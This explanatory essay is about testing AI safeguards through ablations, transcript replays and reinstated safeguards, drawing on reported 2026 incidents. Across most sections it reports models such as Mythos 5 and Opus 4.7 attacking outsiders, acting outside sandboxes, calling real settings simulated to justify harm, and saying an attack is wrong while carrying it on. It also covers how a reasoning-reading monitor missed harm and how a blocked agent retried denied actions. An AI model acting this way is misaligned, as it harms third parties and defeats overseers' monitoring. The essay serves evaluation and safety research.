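A safe, well-controlled experiment can still give a wrong idea of what a safeguard contributes in ordinary use, as happened at Anthropic with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company trained two versions of the model. Training for one version included a few sets of tasks meant to teach it to respect limits, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained the other version without these tasks and also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than might appear between two similar training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

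Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more prone to misbehave. The model attacked outsiders during hacking exercises that had no solution within their limits and gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Anthropic's tests had never included an exercise like this. After the incidents, researchers took a copy of the model saved midway through training and continued its training with a wider range of such tasks. They then scored the copy and the released model for biased reasoning in 12 new scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. The copy averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1. The researchers had built the scenarios to draw biased reasoning out of Mythos 5 and other released models, which may exaggerate the gap, but the result still suggests that the safeguard was valuable, although it had looked dispensable in earlier tests.

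### Five ways a result can fail to carry over

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The model thinks it is being tested | Its reasoning mentions a test, or its behaviour changes when researchers change cues about the setting |
| The tasks are unusual | The result differs widely between sets of tasks, or depends on conditions that are rare in recorded traffic |
| The removal disturbs more than the safeguard | A dummy change also has an effect, or unrelated abilities change |
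| The twin model is too small | The effect grows or shrinks steadily across twins of different sizes |
| Users or attackers adapt | The difference between the groups keeps changing in the weeks after the safeguard does |

Unusual tasks are the easiest of these problems to overlook, because they can't be detected from a single set of tasks. Anthropic had several models continue the transcripts of its incidents from just before a harmful step. Opus 5 declined to take the step in every continuation of Mythos 5's transcript, about half the continuations of Opus 4.7's, and almost none of the continuations of an internal research model's. Someone who used only one of the transcripts could have concluded that Opus 5 was very safe or very dangerous, depending on which one they chose.

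A model can also show a low rate of harm because the test makes harm difficult. UK AISI put eight models through simulated hacking challenges, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned about practical barriers, so it might attack more often where attacks are easier. Experimenters should therefore record why a model held back as well as whether it did.

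Anthropic's replays also include a good example of a dummy change. The internal research model had backed away from one target after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. They then wrote the opening of its reasoning for it. An opening that called the setting real made it back away every time, but a neutral opening, the dummy change, also raised the rate to 14 percent. The fair estimate of the effect of calling the setting real is therefore the gap between 14 and 100 percent. With a weaker opening, the act of inserting text could have accounted for most of the apparent effect.

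Model size matters for data filters, which removed more knowledge from larger models, so a small twin would have understated what they do.

Adaptation takes time to appear, so a single average can hide it. Suppose an operator loosens a filter for a random half of its users. That half receives 1 more harmful answer per million requests than the other half in the first week, 2 more in the second, 6 more in the fourth and 15 more in the eighth. A two-week test would make the change look almost harmless. Plotting the difference week by week would show that it was still growing, so the test should continue or the operator should restore the strict setting.

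### When the model suspects a test

A model's suspicions about its setting can distort results in opposite directions. It may behave better than usual if it suspects that researchers are checking its conduct, but if it suspects that nothing around it is real, it may do things it would otherwise avoid, since nobody could be hurt.

An agent that suspects it is in a test or a game may behave differently, which changes how valuable a safeguard looks. Suppose an agent without a monitor does harm in 8 of every 100 ordinary tasks, and a monitor prevents three-quarters of this harm, or 6 cases. If the agent recognises the test and does harm in only 1 task per 100, the monitor appears to prevent 0.75 cases. If it treats the test as a game and does harm in 40, the monitor appears to prevent 30. The share of harm prevented is three-quarters each time, so it is more likely than the number of cases to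 hold in ordinary use. But this assumes the monitor works equally well whatever the agent believes. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may miss more harm when the agent reasons that the task isn't real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models in UK AISI's 100 simulated challenges suspected that the results of their actions were fabricated or that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra said the results were fabricated in 89 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 percent for the others. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted the thought, so the true rate of suspicion during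 the task is probably between 2 and 45 percent.

Later Claude models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5 in these challenges, but they also recognised the challenges as alignment tests much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the tests. Comparing runs in which a model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't would not separate the two, because the runs may differ in other ways, such as how convincing the scenario was. Randomly varying the cues that suggest a test would be better.

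Knowing how models recognise a test also helps. For UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, researchers took summaries of real tasks that the institute had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them in a simulated environment. Three Claude models could not reliably tell these runs from the originals, so the environment gave them little sign of a test. When prompted, however, the models could still tell the institute's alignment tests from real use. They must have recognised the tests from the tasks, so rewriting the tasks would have helped more than making the environment still more realistic.

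### Editing the evidence in recorded incidents

Researchers can vary the cues in a replay by stopping a recorded transcript at a chosen point, changing what the model has just read and letting it continue. Anthropic's researchers edited the transcripts of the summer's incidents in this way to see which evidence would have changed the models' behaviour. In the longer replays, another model made up the results of each action, so nothing reached a real system.

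Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the internet a simulation while it prepared to publish a malicious software package. The researchers replayed the transcript from just before it committed to this plan and added signs that the setting was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88 percent of continuations, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent. When replayed from an earlier point, it acted outside its sandbox in roughly three-quarters or more of continuations, whichever evidence it saw.

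Unambiguous evidence did change Mythos 5's behaviour. When the researchers added a line stating that the address was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. It looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of these continuations.

Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence better than it did during the incident. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the transcript separately, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 percent of its actions. The evidence was the same, so the context must have changed how the model interpreted it. A short test of whether a model can recognise a real system would miss this problem.

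The effect of a reminder also depended on when Mythos 5 read it. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the replayed step | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Testing the reminder only immediately before the dangerous step would have shown it to be 90 percent effective. But the incident ran to nearly 1,900 actions, and an instruction given once at the start might have had little influence by the end. Safeguards for long tasks need to be tested with as many actions between the instruction and the dangerous step as there would be in ordinary use.

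Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, so adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. The model interacted with the company's site in 67 percent of continuations with the record and 69 percent without it. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of those continuations involved only reading pages or data. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

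The edits show that Opus 4.7 lacked a clear statement of what it was allowed to attack, which evaluators can easily supply. If the researchers had tested only edits for realism, they might have concluded that nothing in the transcript could restrain the model. The same statement might restrain Mythos 5 less, since the effect of its reminder faded quickly.

These replays are better evidence of what influences a model partway through an incident than of how often it would start one. The edited transcripts still contained everything the model had done before the chosen point, and models tend to continue what they have been doing. Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain some of the misbehaviour. Measuring how often a model gets into such a situation requires running the task from the beginning.

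### A simulated copy of the incidents

Anthropic did this with simulated hacking exercises that had no solution within their stated limits. It ran each model 150 times, with another model simulating the surrounding internet and trying to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, planted malicious code or broke into an outsider's system. UK AISI used 100 similar challenges and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code.

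| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's exercises | Attempted delivery in UK AISI's challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

In both tests, Mythos 5 was much worse than the other three models, so that conclusion doesn't depend on one set of scenarios. The measured rates vary more with the test. Mythos 5.1's two rates differ by a factor of about 100, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 UK AISI runs, so its 8 percent rate may be too low. With real internet access at UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions about a quarter as often as it did severe harm in Anthropic's exercises. Ordinary users rarely give an agent an impossible hacking task, so the rate in normal use should be lower still.

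The models' statements make the result harder to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they said the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it called the infrastructure real but said the people were bots or actors. All three models were right that they were in a simulation, and attacking an imaginary company harms nobody, so their behaviour doesn't show that they would knowingly attack a real one.

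However, models had said the same thing in the summer's incidents, when it was false. If S means that a model says its setting is simulated, the overall rate of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(S)\,P(\text{harm}\mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(\text{harm}\mid \text{not } S)$$

For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the second term was zero in these exercises. If a hypothetical model says that its setting is simulated in 60 percent of test runs, and does harm in 55 percent of those runs and in no others, its overall rate of harm is 33 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic. If the hypothetical model said its setting was simulated in 0.76 percent of ordinary use and otherwise behaved as it did in the test, its rate of harm on similar tasks would be about 0.4 percent.

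This calculation is valid only if believing the setting is simulated leads to the harm. A model may instead settle on a plan and then call the setting simulated to justify it. It would then make this claim whenever it had a tempting plan, so a low rate of such claims in everyday traffic offers little reassurance. The edited transcripts suggest that something like this happened with Mythos 5, because changing what it said about the setting barely changed what it did. Researchers could test whether the same is true of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 by adding equally strong signs of reality to their harmful runs. If the models then stopped, the rate of about 30 percent would mostly reflect the simulation, but if they carried on, the finding would be much more serious.

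Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, since a model that wrongly says a real setting is a simulation can do real damage. But it doesn't justify quoting the rate of misbehaviour in a simulation as a forecast of the rate in ordinary use.

### What a model says it would do

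Asking a model which safeguards it needs would take much less effort than removing them and measuring the result. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* announced a test of how far such answers can be trusted. The researchers replayed the case in which Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a volunteer's software project.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers made up to 16 edits to one of these summaries to make it clearer that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The edits included statements that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that an attack would have real consequences. Mythos 5 then continued the task for up to 50 turns with simulated responses. Separately, the researchers asked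 it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. With only 25 runs, the true rate of stopping could be as high as 11 percent, but that is still far below how often it said the attack would be harmful. Adding a section to the summary that told it not to attack reduced the number of runs in which it continued or prepared to continue to 3 of 25. As with the operator's note to Opus 4.7, a direct instruction had a much larger effect than a description of the facts.

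Other parts of the edited summary still listed ways to continue the attack among the next steps, so Mythos 5 had conflicting guidance. An operator would normally state such limits in the system prompt or the user's message, where they might have more effect. But the transcript did not make the attack inevitable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

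Six of the seven models in UK AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear just for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Because the gap depends on the question, anyone measuring it should try several wordings before deciding how honest or well informed a model is.

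A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also useless as a forecast if the model can always deny that the condition holds. Anthropic's researchers asked the internal research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, then continued with its task in 210 of the 225, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. What it said and what it did are logically compatible, since it never granted that the target was real.

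The model's answers also depended on when it was asked. Anthropic's researchers paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, the rate was close to zero. In UK AISI's replay, it became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs the results of its actions suggested the maintainer was real. A model interviewed before a task begins may therefore answer much more cautiously than it would several hundred actions later.

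Admissions of fault are not much more reliable than reassurances. Opus 4.7 said in 75 percent of answers that it was authorised to attack the real company, but when researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation. When researchers described the internal research model's biased reasoning and asked about it, the model at least partly admitted to the bias in every answer. These admissions were accurate, but models may also concede when a leading question wrongly implies a fault. Researchers could check by asking the same question after a stretch of sound reasoning and counting how often the model still admits to bias.

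Models predict their own behaviour better on simple requests, as in Gondil's experiment on refusals. A refusal is a single decision made immediately after the request, whereas an agent's conduct in a long task also depends on its earlier actions.

If a model says that it doesn't need a network limit because it would never attack a real person, an experimenter should test that claim in a simulation with the limit on and off. If the model's behaviour contradicts its answer, the experimenter should rely on the behaviour. A model's account can still suggest a useful experiment. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times before and during its attack on outsiders. Anthropic's researchers replayed the internal research model's transcript with an instruction that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty. In every replay that began at the point where its target had gone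 down, the model ended the task within four turns. This is strong evidence that a working exit would have prevented that incident. The researchers could not have obtained this evidence by asking the model whether it wanted an exit.

### Putting the missing safeguards back

The reverse of an ablation is to take a record of harm that happened without a safeguard and test how the safeguard would have responded. Anthropic did this for the three incidents it had studied in depth. It tested Fable 5's cyber classifiers and the classifier behind auto mode, a Claude Code setting that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It also tested a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning and actions afterwards.

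| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Actions that auto mode would have denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Monitor reading the reasoning | Missed it | Caught it | Caught it |

The cyber classifiers flagged every transcript within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have ended the legitimate test before anything went wrong. When Anthropic applied similar classifiers to the actions alone, they flagged more than 40 percent of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. The replay is good evidence that an ordinary user of Fable 5 would struggle to carry out such an attack, but it doesn't show that the classifiers can distinguish an authorised attack from an unauthorised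 one, as they would have to in a hacking test.

The effect of flagging a given percentage of actions also depends on the safeguard. A single flag from the cyber classifiers ends the session, whereas auto mode only denies the action, and the agent can try another. If auto mode denied each action independently with a probability of 7 percent, it would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of denying at least one of 100 actions, but an average of 93 would still go ahead. Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents but might not have stopped the third, because that attack looked like a normal hacking exercise and the auto-mode classifier had instructions to allow such exercises.

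A recorded transcript is unreliable after the first denial, so Anthropic ran a limited number of replays in which the models continued from the denied actions. Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried slightly different versions of the same action, which auto mode denied again. Anthropic did not run enough replays to estimate how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

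The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent. But in the internal research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm, and it flagged nothing without that reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents.

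That combination might still be a poor choice in practice, because a replay of harmful transcripts can't measure false alarms. If the version without reasoning also flagged half the actions in harmless hacking exercises, staff would soon stop reading its alerts. Anthropic would need to run both versions on a large random sample of ordinary transcripts and have people check what they flagged. Anthropic also built its blocking monitors after the incidents, so hindsight may have improved their results, as with OpenAI's monitors. The results for the cyber classifiers and auto mode are more informative, because Anthropic did not build either for this kind of failure. A better test of the new monitors would be an incident their designers had never seen.
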